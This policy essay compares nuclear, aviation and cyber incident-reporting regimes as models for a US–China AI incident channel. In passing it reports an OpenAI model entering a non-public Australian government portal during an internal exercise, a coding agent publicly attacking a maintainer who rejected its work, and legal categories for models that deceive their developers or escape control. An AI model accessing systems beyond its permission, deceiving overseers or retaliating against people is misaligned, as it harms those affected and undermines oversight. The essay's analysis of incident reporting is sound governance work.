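# Nuclear, aviation and cyber incident sharing as models for international AI incident reporting

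## What it would mean for rival states to share AI incident reports

International AI incident reporting means governments tell each other when an AI system has caused serious harm or come close to it. Little of it exists yet, but nuclear regulators, airlines and software makers have shared reports of failures across borders for decades. Both supporters and critics of a similar arrangement for AI tend to argue from those precedents. The debate gained practical importance in September 2026, when the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents.

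An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system causes harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Definitions differ on whether an incident must have caused harm. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, counts an event as an incident only if it leads to harm, and calls an event that could plausibly lead to harm an "AI hazard".

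A case from 2026 shows how much that choice can matter. In June, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which belongs to Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached records tied to individual patients, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The Australian government learned of the incident only in September. The prime minister called its direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

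This was an incident if entering a government system without permission counts as harm. If harm requires a leaked patient record, it was a near miss, and a rule that covered only completed harm would not have required OpenAI to report it.

### Warning, learning and repair

"Incident sharing" often means one of three things. The first is warning another state while it still has time to protect itself. Such a warning can be short, and even partly wrong, as long as it comes early. The second is learning from a failure afterwards, which calls for a slow, candid account of the causes, written so that anyone running a similar system can use it. The third is getting a flaw fixed before somebody exploits it. That report has to reach whoever can fix the flaw and, until it is fixed, as few other people as possible.

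The aims of warning others quickly, investigating fully and informing the public conflict. An investigator who waits for the full story will be too late to warn anyone, and a detailed public account of an unrepaired flaw helps attackers.

Each of the older systems developed mainly for one purpose. States built the nuclear notification system to warn each other of accidents, after the Soviet Union was slow to tell its neighbours about Chernobyl in 1986. Aviation investigates accidents and encourages no-blame reporting so that others can learn from what went wrong. No-blame reporting limits the use of a report to punish the person who made it. In cybersecurity, coordinated vulnerability disclosure and the public CVE catalogue of known flaws help people fix those flaws. The three systems overlap somewhat, but because their main purposes differ, it is risky to cite the success of one as proof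 that AI incident sharing in general can succeed.

In the Medicare case, a warning in June would have let Australian officials check the portal's logs and close off access while the evidence was recent. A report written for learning would have explained to other AI developers how an internal exercise came to reach a live government system, and one written for repair would have told the portal's operator which opening the model had used. The news arrived in September, when it was of almost no use as a warning but could still help with learning and repair.

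### The US–China incident channel

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the American proposal on 20 September 2026, after talks in New York with the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng. Bessent described a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, the Associated Press reported in *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (ABC News, 2026). China's state news agency, Xinhua, mentioned only a discussion of issues "relating to AI". *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Americans kept export controls on AI chips out of the proposal and that China did not at first say whether it accepted.

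The two governments reached an agreement within the week, at the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), released late on 25 September, Washington time, announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", as quoted in Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. On 26 September, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own list of outcomes, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), which included a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents".

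The White House said both sides had agreed to adopt the new term, but the Chinese text keeps the old one. This may be only a difference in presentation, but if "super intelligence" covers only the most advanced systems, the two phrases describe different sets of events. Both governments also announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due "by November" in the American version and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one. The Chinese list has a separate item for a planned memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries, which suggests that Beijing does not see the AI channel as a military hotline.

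Berkowitz immediately pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. A week later Bessent gave an interview, which Axios headlined *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026). The proposal was still to come, so the leaders had apparently agreed on the principle and left the mechanism for later.

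In prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent confirmed that the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected them to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command. EconoTimes noted that China's public summary listed neither topic. Bessent added that the two countries "should harbor no illusions" about their differences.

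In September he described the channel as being for incidents that could affect national security, but by November he was describing one in which each government would swiftly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. Suppose that OpenAI's model had entered a Chinese health portal instead of an Australian one, and had taken nothing. Under the November description, Washington might have to notify Beijing if the event counted as serious. It might not have to under the September one, since a portal for health statistics is not obviously a matter of national security. A reporting threshold, the rule for which events states must report, is meant to settle such cases in advance.

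By 17 November there was still no public threshold, and neither government had explained who would staff the channel or what the two sides should do after an alert, EconoTimes reported. The article cited Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place as a separate meeting. The governments had announced no date for one by 17 November. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report of that interview, contains nothing about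 the incident channel. Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a less dependable source than the wire agencies. None of these remarks settled the threshold, the staffing or the duties that follow an alert. The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

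### What companies must tell their governments

Even with a well-staffed channel, governments can share only what they know. Private companies build most of the leading models, run the tests and hold the logs, so a government learns of an incident when the company reports it or when outsiders can see the damage. Domestic reporting law therefore limits what states can share, and it requires companies to report rather little.

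California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which in practice means the largest laboratories. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

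- theft of, tampering with or other unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control over a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

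The deception category is the most relevant to near misses because it requires no injury. But from the public facts, the Medicare episode seems to fit none of the four categories. Reports might also never reach the federal government, which would run any channel to Beijing, because SB 53 allows the Office of Emergency Services to forward them but does not require it to.

Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act instead requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, to report serious incidents to the authorities of the member state where they happened. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers normally have 15 days to report, but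 only ten for a death and two for disrupted infrastructure. The Act as adopted applied these rules from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules that give Article 73 most of its scope. They would apply by December 2027 at the latest for uses the Act lists as high-risk, and by August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Since 2 August 2025, Article 55 has separately required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. This duty is the closer European match for a US–China channel because it applies to the model rather than to a particular use.

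China's shortest reporting deadlines come from cybersecurity law. Rules from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, have applied since 1 November 2025 and grade network incidents by severity. For the more serious grades, operators of critical information infrastructure must report within one hour, and most other network operators within four hours. The rules cover incidents that damage networks, information systems or data, whatever the cause. They would apply if an AI agent broke into a Chinese system, but probably not if a model deceived its developer in a laboratory and damaged nothing.

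Officials in Beijing could learn of an incident within an afternoon and officials in Sacramento only after two weeks, while neither might learn of a dangerous near miss. If two governments agreed to share a wider range of events than their domestic rules cover, they would have to report events that no company is required to tell them about.

### What an imperfect analogy can teach

Scholars debating precedents have mostly focused on nuclear technology. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 English-language papers and reports that draw lessons for governing AI from nuclear history. She found them by searching academic databases and the web, then grouped them by the problem they address: the early years of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions and agreements,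 and domestic safety regulation.

Critics of the nuclear analogy tend to raise the same objections. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy. Software is harder to detect and monitor than uranium. Companies lead AI development, while governments controlled nuclear technology from early on. AI also changes quickly and unpredictably, and states do not agree about its dangers the way they broadly agreed about nuclear dangers after Hiroshima.

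Hatz accepts the differences between nuclear technology and AI but argues that the comparison is still useful. In her account, authors use nuclear history for purposes that do not require the two fields to match, such as finding concepts to describe rivalry and making ambitious proposals easier to discuss. The history can also help identify policies that would not work for AI because their success depended on some feature of nuclear technology that AI lacks.

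This argument gives good reason to study the precedents but little reason to copy them. Her selection also favours the argument somewhat, because she left out works that discuss the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case. A critic who dismissed the comparison in a few pages would therefore not be among the 43. Still, the approach suits incident reporting well, because it involves identifying the feature that made each older system work and then checking whether AI has it.

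Her review also shows that there is little work on this question. The international proposals she describes mostly concern inspection, arms control and bodies modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Incident reporting comes up under domestic regulation, where Ortega (2025) draws on nuclear power and aviation and recommends that AI developers decide in advance which events they will report. Governments that distrust each other have even more reason to decide this in advance.

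### Three tests for a precedent

A scheme that works among friends may fail between rivals, and three questions help to find out where.

States may be reluctant to report AI incidents honestly to a rival, because an honest report may embarrass the government, expose a company to lawsuits and reveal how capable a secret model is. The rival will seldom be able to check for omissions. If a state reports only the events that its rival would have discovered anyway, the reports add little.

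A state that receives an incident report may be able to misuse it. A description of how an agent entered a protected portal is also a set of instructions for entering it. The recipient could also use the report against the state that sent it. The United States announced tighter limits on China's access to AI chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and the day after the meeting Bessent spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, as AsiaOne reported. Officials in Beijing could reasonably wonder where an admission about one of those models would end up. Ding (2024), a study that Hatz covers, found a similar difficulty in American nuclear safety cooperation with Moscow and Beijing, where exchanges about more complex technology required more trust because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

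An incident report is more useful if the recipient can act on it. If Australian officials had been told in time, they could have inspected a portal that they ran themselves. It is much less clear what Beijing could do if told that an American laboratory had lost control of a model inside its own data centre, unless the report included enough technical detail to recognise the model on Chinese networks. That is the detail an American official would be most reluctant to send.

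## Nuclear accidents: warning other states and rating severity

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government told none of its neighbours. Two days later, a worker's contaminated shoes set off a radiation alarm at the Forsmark power station in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away. The wind direction led Swedish officials to suspect the Soviet Union, and Swedish diplomats asked Moscow for an explanation. That evening, the Soviet government published a statement of a few sentences.

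Government experts met in Vienna that summer and drafted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in less than a month. It came into force on 27 October 1986, six months after the explosion.

### What the Convention requires

A state's duty to notify applies only if radioactive material has escaped or is likely to escape. The release must also be one that has crossed or could cross a border and that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The duty covers reactors wherever they are, fuel and waste facilities, the transport of fuel and waste, and radioisotopes used in medicine, industry and spacecraft.

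The treaty covers likely releases as well as actual ones, so a state may have to warn others before anyone abroad is harmed. But the treaty sets no numerical threshold for "significance", and the state that had the accident is the first to judge whether a release qualifies.

Once the duty applies, the state must "forthwith" tell the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and, directly or through the IAEA, the countries that may be affected. This first notice gives the nature of the accident, its time and, where appropriate, its exact location. The IAEA passes it on to its other members. The state must then send any information it has that would help others protect themselves: the cause, the size and make-up of the release, the weather, monitoring results and any protective measures. It must keep this information up to date and answer questions from affected countries. Every party keeps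 a contact point available at all hours.

These demands are modest. The notice can give an "assumed" cause, so the state doesn't have to finish an investigation first, and it can mark its later information as confidential. The treaty sets no penalty for failing to notify. Disputes can go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but parties may opt out of both, as the United States, China and the Soviet Union did.

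A separate article covers accidents with nuclear weapons, and under it states "may" give notice but are not required to. A notice could reveal where a state keeps its warheads or how it moves them, and a binding duty might have kept the nuclear powers out of the treaty. All five recognised nuclear-weapon states declared that they intended to report weapons accidents voluntarily.

An AI agreement could copy this exemption, but it would be harder to decide what it covers, because a company can sell the same AI model to a hospital and to an army, whereas a power reactor and a warhead are different objects in different places.

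### Learning from faults in private

The IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency run the International Reporting System for Operating Experience to help engineers learn from one another's failures, something the Convention does little to support. National coordinators submit reports on faults that may hold lessons for other plants, including many faults that released no radioactive material. Each report covers what happened, why, and what the operator changed. Only regulators, operators and similar bodies can read the full reports, but the two agencies publish periodic summaries for everyone else. They restrict access because they expect operators to be more candid when the press and the courts cannot see the reports.

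Chernobyl was partly a failure of this kind of learning, and alerting Sweden faster would not have fixed that. In 1983, Soviet engineers at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania saw that inserting the control rods could briefly increase the power of a reactor of the same design, but this did not lead to effective changes at other plants before 1986.

### Rating severity: INES and Fukushima

The two agencies introduced INES in 1990 to help officials explain to the public how serious an event is. Level 0 has no safety significance, levels 1 to 3 are "incidents" and levels 4 to 7 are "accidents". Each step up is meant to represent roughly a tenfold increase in severity. Officials judge an event by three criteria:

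- its effects on people and the environment;
- the loss of radiological barriers and control inside the facility;
- the weakening of "defence in depth", the layers of protection that stop a fault from becoming an accident.

The highest result becomes the rating. An event that only weakened defence in depth cannot go above level 3, so the scale includes near misses but ranks them below accidents. A standard example of level 3 is the 1989 fire at the Vandellòs plant in Spain, which disabled safety systems but released no radioactive material.

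The country where the event happened assigns the rating. The IAEA encourages countries to share events at level 2 or above within 24 hours, but the rating does not trigger the Convention's duty to notify. So a state may have to warn its neighbours before anyone has rated the accident, and it may have no duty to notify them of a level 3 event that released no radiation.

At Fukushima, Japan was in touch with the IAEA on the day of the earthquake, 11 March 2011, but took a month to settle on a rating. The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, began with a provisional level 4, then raised it to 5 on 18 March and to 7 on 12 April. By then it had an estimate of the release, about 130,000 terabecquerels of iodine-131 and 6,000 of caesium-137 (a terabecquerel is a trillion radioactive decays per second). Under INES, each unit of caesium-137 counts as 40 units of iodine-131 because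 caesium contaminates land for much longer. The total was therefore equivalent to roughly 370,000 terabecquerels of iodine-131, far above the level 7 threshold of several tens of thousands. Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission put the total at 630,000. Chernobyl, at about 5.2 million, is also rated level 7 because the scale has no higher level.

The main criticism of INES is that governments rate their own accidents. Japan's regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and a high rating for Fukushima would have embarrassed both. By 15 March 2011, France's regulator, with less information, had publicly called the accident a level 6, while the official rating was still 4. Japan raised its rating to 7 on 12 April. The delay does not prove bad faith, since the tsunami had cut power to the plant's instruments and estimating the release took time. An AI severity scale that left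 ratings to the developer or its government would have the same weakness, and outsiders would have less evidence to check the ratings against.

### When a state says nothing

In late September and early October 2017, monitoring stations across Europe picked up ruthenium-106, a radioactive product of nuclear fission. The IAEA asked governments whether they knew of an event that could explain it, and none reported one. France's radiation safety institute used weather data to trace the cloud to somewhere between the Volga and the Urals. In November, Russia's weather service published readings from near the Mayak reprocessing plant that were nearly a thousand times the previous month's level. Rosatom, the state nuclear company, denied that Mayak was the source. In 2019 Olivier Masson and colleagues, writing in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, combined more than 1,300 measurements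 and concluded that the release had probably come from Mayak, which Russia has never accepted.

Scientists thus showed that a release had gone unreported, but they got no admission. Russia may not have broken the Convention. The concentrations over Europe were harmless, so Russia could argue that the release had no "radiological safety significance" for the countries that measured it.

The explosion at Nyonoksa, a naval test range on the White Sea, involved a weapon. On 8 August 2019, Russia's defence ministry reported that a rocket engine had exploded and that radiation levels were normal. The nearby city of Severodvinsk had posted a notice on its website about a brief rise in radiation, but the notice then disappeared. Two days later, Rosatom acknowledged that five of its staff had died while working on an "isotope power source". In October, the United States said that a nuclear reaction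 had occurred while Russia was recovering a nuclear-powered cruise missile.

Stations in the nuclear test-ban treaty's monitoring network had recorded the blast. In the following days, several Russian stations that sample the air for radioactive particles stopped sending data, and a Russian official said sending it was voluntary. A state can therefore interfere with monitors on its own territory, though not with those in other countries.

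In both cases, the Convention did not get Russia to notify other states promptly. Other governments learned what they did because instruments already running for other purposes detected radioactive material and shock waves that had travelled from the accidents. A government thinking of hiding a large accident knows that its neighbours will probably find out, which gives it a reason to report it first.

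### What would expose a hidden AI incident?

No instrument does this for AI in general. If a model escapes its developer's control inside a data centre, it releases nothing like the radioactive material that can drift across a border after a nuclear accident.

An incident that reaches other people's computers leaves traces that the owners may find. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, report that some state-run influence campaigns produced no signal in any developer's systems and were discovered only through national intelligence and investigative journalism. Employees can also leak information. These sources give governments some chance of discovering an incident that a rival has not reported, but much less consistently than air monitoring does.

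AI incidents are also harder to attribute. The ruthenium's chemistry suggested that it came from recently used reactor fuel, and the wind indicated roughly where it was released. An intruding AI agent can route its traffic through rented servers in any country, and a victim who finds the break-in may not know that an AI system was responsible, let alone whose. The Medicare portal's operator was in principle well placed to notice that intrusion, yet the government learned of it months later.

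Internal incidents, such as a stolen model, a loss of control or a dangerous capability that appears in testing, are therefore the easiest to hide. A promise to report them would depend almost entirely on trust. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) lists late detection among its main concerns even when states are not rivals.

### Testing a threshold for AI

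The Convention's trigger works tolerably well because a radioactive release is a physical event that instruments can measure. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tried to write an equivalent trigger for AI and tested it on real cases. Their framework sorts incidents into "escalate", which calls for international coordination, "alert", which calls for sharing information or support, and "discard".

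Assessors work through eight criteria in order. They first check whether AI helped cause the incident and whether an exclusion applies, such as one for military use. They then immediately escalate three kinds of event without requiring proof of harm: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, and loss of developer control. For everything else, they look for earlier incidents with the same root cause and judge any they find together with the new one. They then rate the type and severity of harm on a five-level scale. The last three criteria cover spread across borders, irreversible damage abroad, and near misses that reveal a weakness other developers or countries may share.

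The team escalated five of ten incidents, marked two as alerts and discarded three. The five were a cyber-espionage campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code, mass production of sexualised deepfakes with xAI's Grok, psychological harm to chatbot users, a Russian influence campaign, and an effort to seed AI training data with Russian propaganda. An exposed database on Moltbook, an AI-agent platform, became an alert because little harm had occurred but much could have. So did the case of a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work.

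The discarded cases were an alleged ricin plot with no confirmed AI involvement, Israeli military targeting systems, and OpenAI's alleged failure to alert the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting. Military targeting was out of scope, much as the Convention's binding duty does not cover weapons accidents.

The framework was hardest to apply to slow harms. Grok users made about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at the peak, yet a single image might score only 2 or 3 out of 5. OpenAI had estimated that around 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, but no single conversation would justify a call to a foreign government. Both cases escalated only after the assessors had grouped many small events. Even then, neither reached level 4 in any one category under the scale's numerical descriptions, so the decision rested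 partly on judgement.

A notice of a nuclear accident must include the time it started. Harm from months of conversations with AI systems has no clear start time, and it occurs in many countries at once. If any such harm required a notice, the notices would never stop, but if none did, the harm would go unreported. Gomez and colleagues propose measuring the normal rate of harm and reporting unusual changes, as banks do with fraud losses. AI companies would first have to agree on what to count, and at present they publish only occasional figures that use different categories.

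Because the ten cases were hand-picked, they can show where the framework fails but not how often. The team also assessed its own criteria, and other assessors might have reached different results. The espionage campaign raises a more awkward problem for a US–China channel. It was one of the clearest cases for escalation, but the suspected attackers were linked to China, so the US would be unlikely to send China a candid warning about it.

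*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes an American domestic law that would settle what counts as an incident before one occurs. Before releasing a model, a developer would write a "national security case" setting out its claims that the model is safe and the evidence for them. Any event that weakened one of those claims would be an incident, and the developer would have to report it within 24 hours. For example, a company that had claimed its model could not help a novice attack a power grid would have to report a user who was getting such help, even if the power supply was not disrupted.

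Including near misses follows American nuclear practice. In 2024, a utility notified the Nuclear Regulatory Commission because a plant's secondary containment, a backup barrier against radiation, had been out of action for eight hours, although nothing suggested that the reactor was about to melt down. Ortega argues that staff can apply a rule like this quickly, whereas the OECD's test of whether an event "could plausibly" lead to harm may leave them debating while the incident unfolds.

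Ortega's definition gives developers a reason to claim as little as possible, since fewer claims mean fewer reportable events. He acknowledges this and suggests that a government agency review each case before release. Two rival governments would not share such an agency, but they could still agree on a short list of events to report regardless of the damage, like Gomez and colleagues' three immediate triggers.

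How the Medicare incident would be handled depends on the wording of the rule. The phrase "may result" in a rule modelled on the Convention would favour an early warning to Australia, because the incident clearly crossed a border and OpenAI could not have known at first that patient records were untouched. Under Gomez and colleagues' criteria, the incident would escalate at once if it counted as a loss of developer control. Otherwise it would probably be an alert, as a near miss with lessons for other laboratories. Ortega's scheme would exclude it, because the scheme covers only publicly released models and this model was in an internal exercise.

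### Which model for a channel between rivals?

Jeffrey Ding found in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) that sharing complex safety technology takes a great deal of trust. This casts doubt on plans for American and Chinese engineers to fix each other's models, but it is less of an obstacle to sending a short alert.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) similarly suggests that Washington may do better to talk about subjects such as incident reporting and avoid technical cooperation, which could advance China's AI capabilities along with its safety. But incident reporting is hard to separate from technical cooperation. An alert detailed enough to help find an escaped model is a form of technical cooperation, so Ding's condition applies to it in full.

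Erica Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) treats the channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other and may prevent an accidental escalation. Lonergan points out that it is not arms control, because it restrains neither country's AI and has no means of verification or enforcement. The channel could meet this lower standard without every incident being reported, provided it helped when one side was about to misread the other.

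Cold War practice offers some support. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) describes them as a frequently cited model for the AI channel. The centers operate around the clock, and much of their traffic is routine, such as notices of missile launches. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends regular non-emergency exchanges to keep the AI line working.

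China's record with crisis lines is discouraging, however. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) cites Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, who notes that Chinese officials refused American calls during the February 2023 balloon incident. She says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the leadership has decided on a response, which "may take days if not longer". Such a delay would make it hard for China to meet a duty to notify "forthwith", unless Beijing authorised its officials in advance to send and answer a basic alert.

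Christopher LaRoche's warning about missing shared criteria applies even to a hotline that both sides answer. Without such criteria, Beijing may take Washington's report of a malfunction as an excuse. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes that the two governments develop common definitions, notification procedures and post-incident reviews. That seems sensible, though definitions cannot show whether the caller is telling the truth.

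In *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, Y. Tony Yang (2026) rejects the hotline as the main template, observing that nuclear arsenals belong to a few states, sit in known places and answer to chains of command, while most AI risk does not. By September 2026, Chinese models handled most of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers access many models, and American companies were among the users. A fault in a widely used model could appear in dozens of countries before the US or Chinese government knew about it, and a hotline between two senior officials would do little to find it.

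Disease surveillance could add to these models. Under the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, states must report even a single case of certain diseases, such as smallpox. The WHO can also act on unofficial reports by asking a government to confirm them, and the government must give a first reply within 24 hours. On 31 December 2019, the WHO's China office found a notice about pneumonia cases on the Wuhan health authority's website. The WHO asked Beijing for information the next day and received it on 3 January, past the 24-hour deadline. An AI version would need a body that both Washington and Beijing allowed to ask such questions, but the channel they agreed in September is strictly bilateral.

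## Aviation: investigating accidents and reporting near misses without blame

Aviation learns from failure in two ways, which proposals for AI often treat as one. Governments investigate accidents jointly under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on international civil aviation. Separately, pilots, air traffic controllers and other staff confidentially report near misses and their own mistakes. In the United States, NASA runs the system that receives these reports. An accident leaves wreckage and attracts public attention, but a near miss may leave no trace except in the memory of the person who made the mistake, and that person needs a reason to report it.

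### Who investigates a crash

The country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation. It must promptly notify the countries where the aircraft was registered, where it was designed, where its final assembly took place and where the airline is based. Each may send a representative with advisers to take part. ICAO's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*, a guide from the UN agency that writes the annexes, says that a country that lost citizens may also send an expert to visit the site and see the facts released so far. Investigators aim only to prevent future accidents and do not apportion blame or liability.

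The lead country should issue a preliminary report within 30 days of the accident and a public final report within 12 months if possible. If the final report is late, the country must publish a progress statement on each anniversary of the accident. It must also send its draft final report to the other participants, who normally have 30 days to comment, and it should append any comments it rejects.

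IATA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a summary by the airlines' trade association, includes two rules that let other participants act when the lead country doesn't respond. If the lead country neither investigates nor delegates the investigation, another participant can ask to take over, and should go ahead if it gets no reply within 30 days. If the lead country investigates but publishes nothing, a participant can ask for its consent to release a statement about safety problems. The participant can release the statement if it gets no reply within 30 days, but not if the lead country refuses.

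ICAO cannot force anyone to publish accident reports. IATA found in its safety report for 2025 that only 63% of the 203 accidents it recorded between 2019 and 2023 had completed investigations. *Publication of air crash probes falls short, safety advocates say* (Lampert, 2026) quotes IATA's safety director, Mark Searle, who put the share of accidents with published final reports at about half and saw no real progress. Seventeen months after the Air India crash of June 2025, which killed 260 people, India had still not published its final report.

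Few of these gaps are due to rivalry. IATA suggests that many states have lost the capacity to investigate accidents because accidents have become so rare. An AI agreement with similar deadlines would need trained investigators as well as good faith.

### Two crashes between rivals

On 1 September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, a Boeing 747 that had strayed into Soviet airspace on its way from Anchorage to Seoul. All 269 people on board died. Soviet crews recovered the flight recorders that autumn, but Moscow kept this secret and insisted that the airliner had been spying. ICAO had to carry out its first investigation of the shootdown without the recorders.

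Russia handed over the tapes only after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and ICAO published a second report in 1993. The tapes, which the Soviet and then the Russian government had held for almost ten years, contradicted the official Soviet account. They indicated that the crew had flown on a constant heading for more than five hours without noticing that the autopilot was not following the planned route. ICAO had considered that explanation in 1983 but could not confirm it.

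Countries found it easier to agree on how to warn each other than on how to investigate. In 1985, the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union agreed to connect their air traffic control centres in Anchorage, Tokyo and Khabarovsk, so that controllers could call each other about an airliner in trouble. The Soviet Union could agree to this without admitting anything about flight 007.

China cooperated much more after China Eastern flight 5735 dived into a hillside in Guangxi on 21 March 2022, killing 132 people. The aircraft was a Boeing 737, so the United States had a right to take part. KEYT reported that the flight data recorder went to the Washington laboratory of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator. China released a summary of its preliminary findings that April, but did not identify a cause. More than four years after the crash, it still had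 not published a final report, according to Insurance Journal's *Fatal 2022 China Plane Crash Points to Midflight Fuel Cutoff* (2026). Bloomberg's *Fatal 2022 China Plane Crash Points to Deliberate Fuel Cutoff* (2026) reports that the authorities cited national security.

The main findings became public in May 2026, when the NTSB released its analysis in response to a US freedom of information request. The fuel switches for both engines had moved to "cutoff" at 29,000 feet. Chen and Broderick report in *NTSB Documents Shed Light On China Eastern Crash* that the NTSB identified no technical fault that would explain the crash. The release included nothing from the cockpit voice recorder, and an expert told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the signs of a struggle over the controls were not conclusive. The data suggest a deliberate act but do not identify who did it or why.

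US law keeps the NTSB's records of a foreign investigation closed until the lead country publishes its final report or two years have passed since the accident, whichever comes first. These findings became public because of that law. Annex 13 got the recorder to a laboratory in a rival country, which is a considerable achievement, but it did not get China to publish a final report. A Chinese official asked to send an AI agent's logs to an American laboratory would now have good reason to ask what American law might later make public.

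### Reporting a near miss to NASA

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing 92 people. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same high ground. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots did not receive the warning.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme the following year. Pilots hesitated to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over and has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since 1976.

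Pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and dispatchers now file roughly 100,000 reports a year. NASA's analysts read each one and may call the reporter with questions. They then return the part of the form with the reporter's name, stamped with the date as proof of filing. They remove other identifying details before a report enters the public database. If they see an urgent hazard, they alert the FAA, the airport, the manufacturer or whoever else can deal with it, but NASA cannot order anyone to act. NASA publishes broader lessons in a monthly bulletin, *CALLBACK*.

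Gabriel Accascina, a commercial pilot and former UN official, describes one such report in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*. A controller told him to "remain clear" of restricted airspace, but another radio call drowned out part of the message, and he flew in believing he had clearance. Nothing happened, but the same confusion could have killed people on a busier day. A radar track would have shown where he flew, but not why he thought he had clearance.

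In return, the FAA waives the fine or licence suspension for an inadvertent violation if the reporter filed within ten days and the FAA has not found them in violation during the previous five years. It can still put the violation on record. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or incompetence, and NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the reporter's name attached.

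Annex 19, ICAO's annex on safety management, sets a similar principle for all ICAO members. States should not release data from safety reporting systems to the public or use it to discipline or prosecute staff. They can make exceptions for gross negligence, wilful misconduct or crime, and where an authority decides that the needs of justice outweigh the harm to future reporting. Annex 13 applies a similar balancing test to cockpit recordings and witness statements. These exceptions may leave pilots in countries with aggressive prosecutors worried that what they report will be used against them.

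### How much of aviation's safety comes from reporting?

IATA's figures show the accident rate falling from 3.72 per million flights in 2005 to 1.32 in 2025. IATA credits safety management, technology, training and culture together, and the figures do not show how much each contributed. The effects are hard to separate after the TWA crash, for example, because it also led the FAA to require airliners to carry an alarm that warns of approaching ground. Crashes into terrain then became much rarer, probably more because of the alarm than because of the reports.

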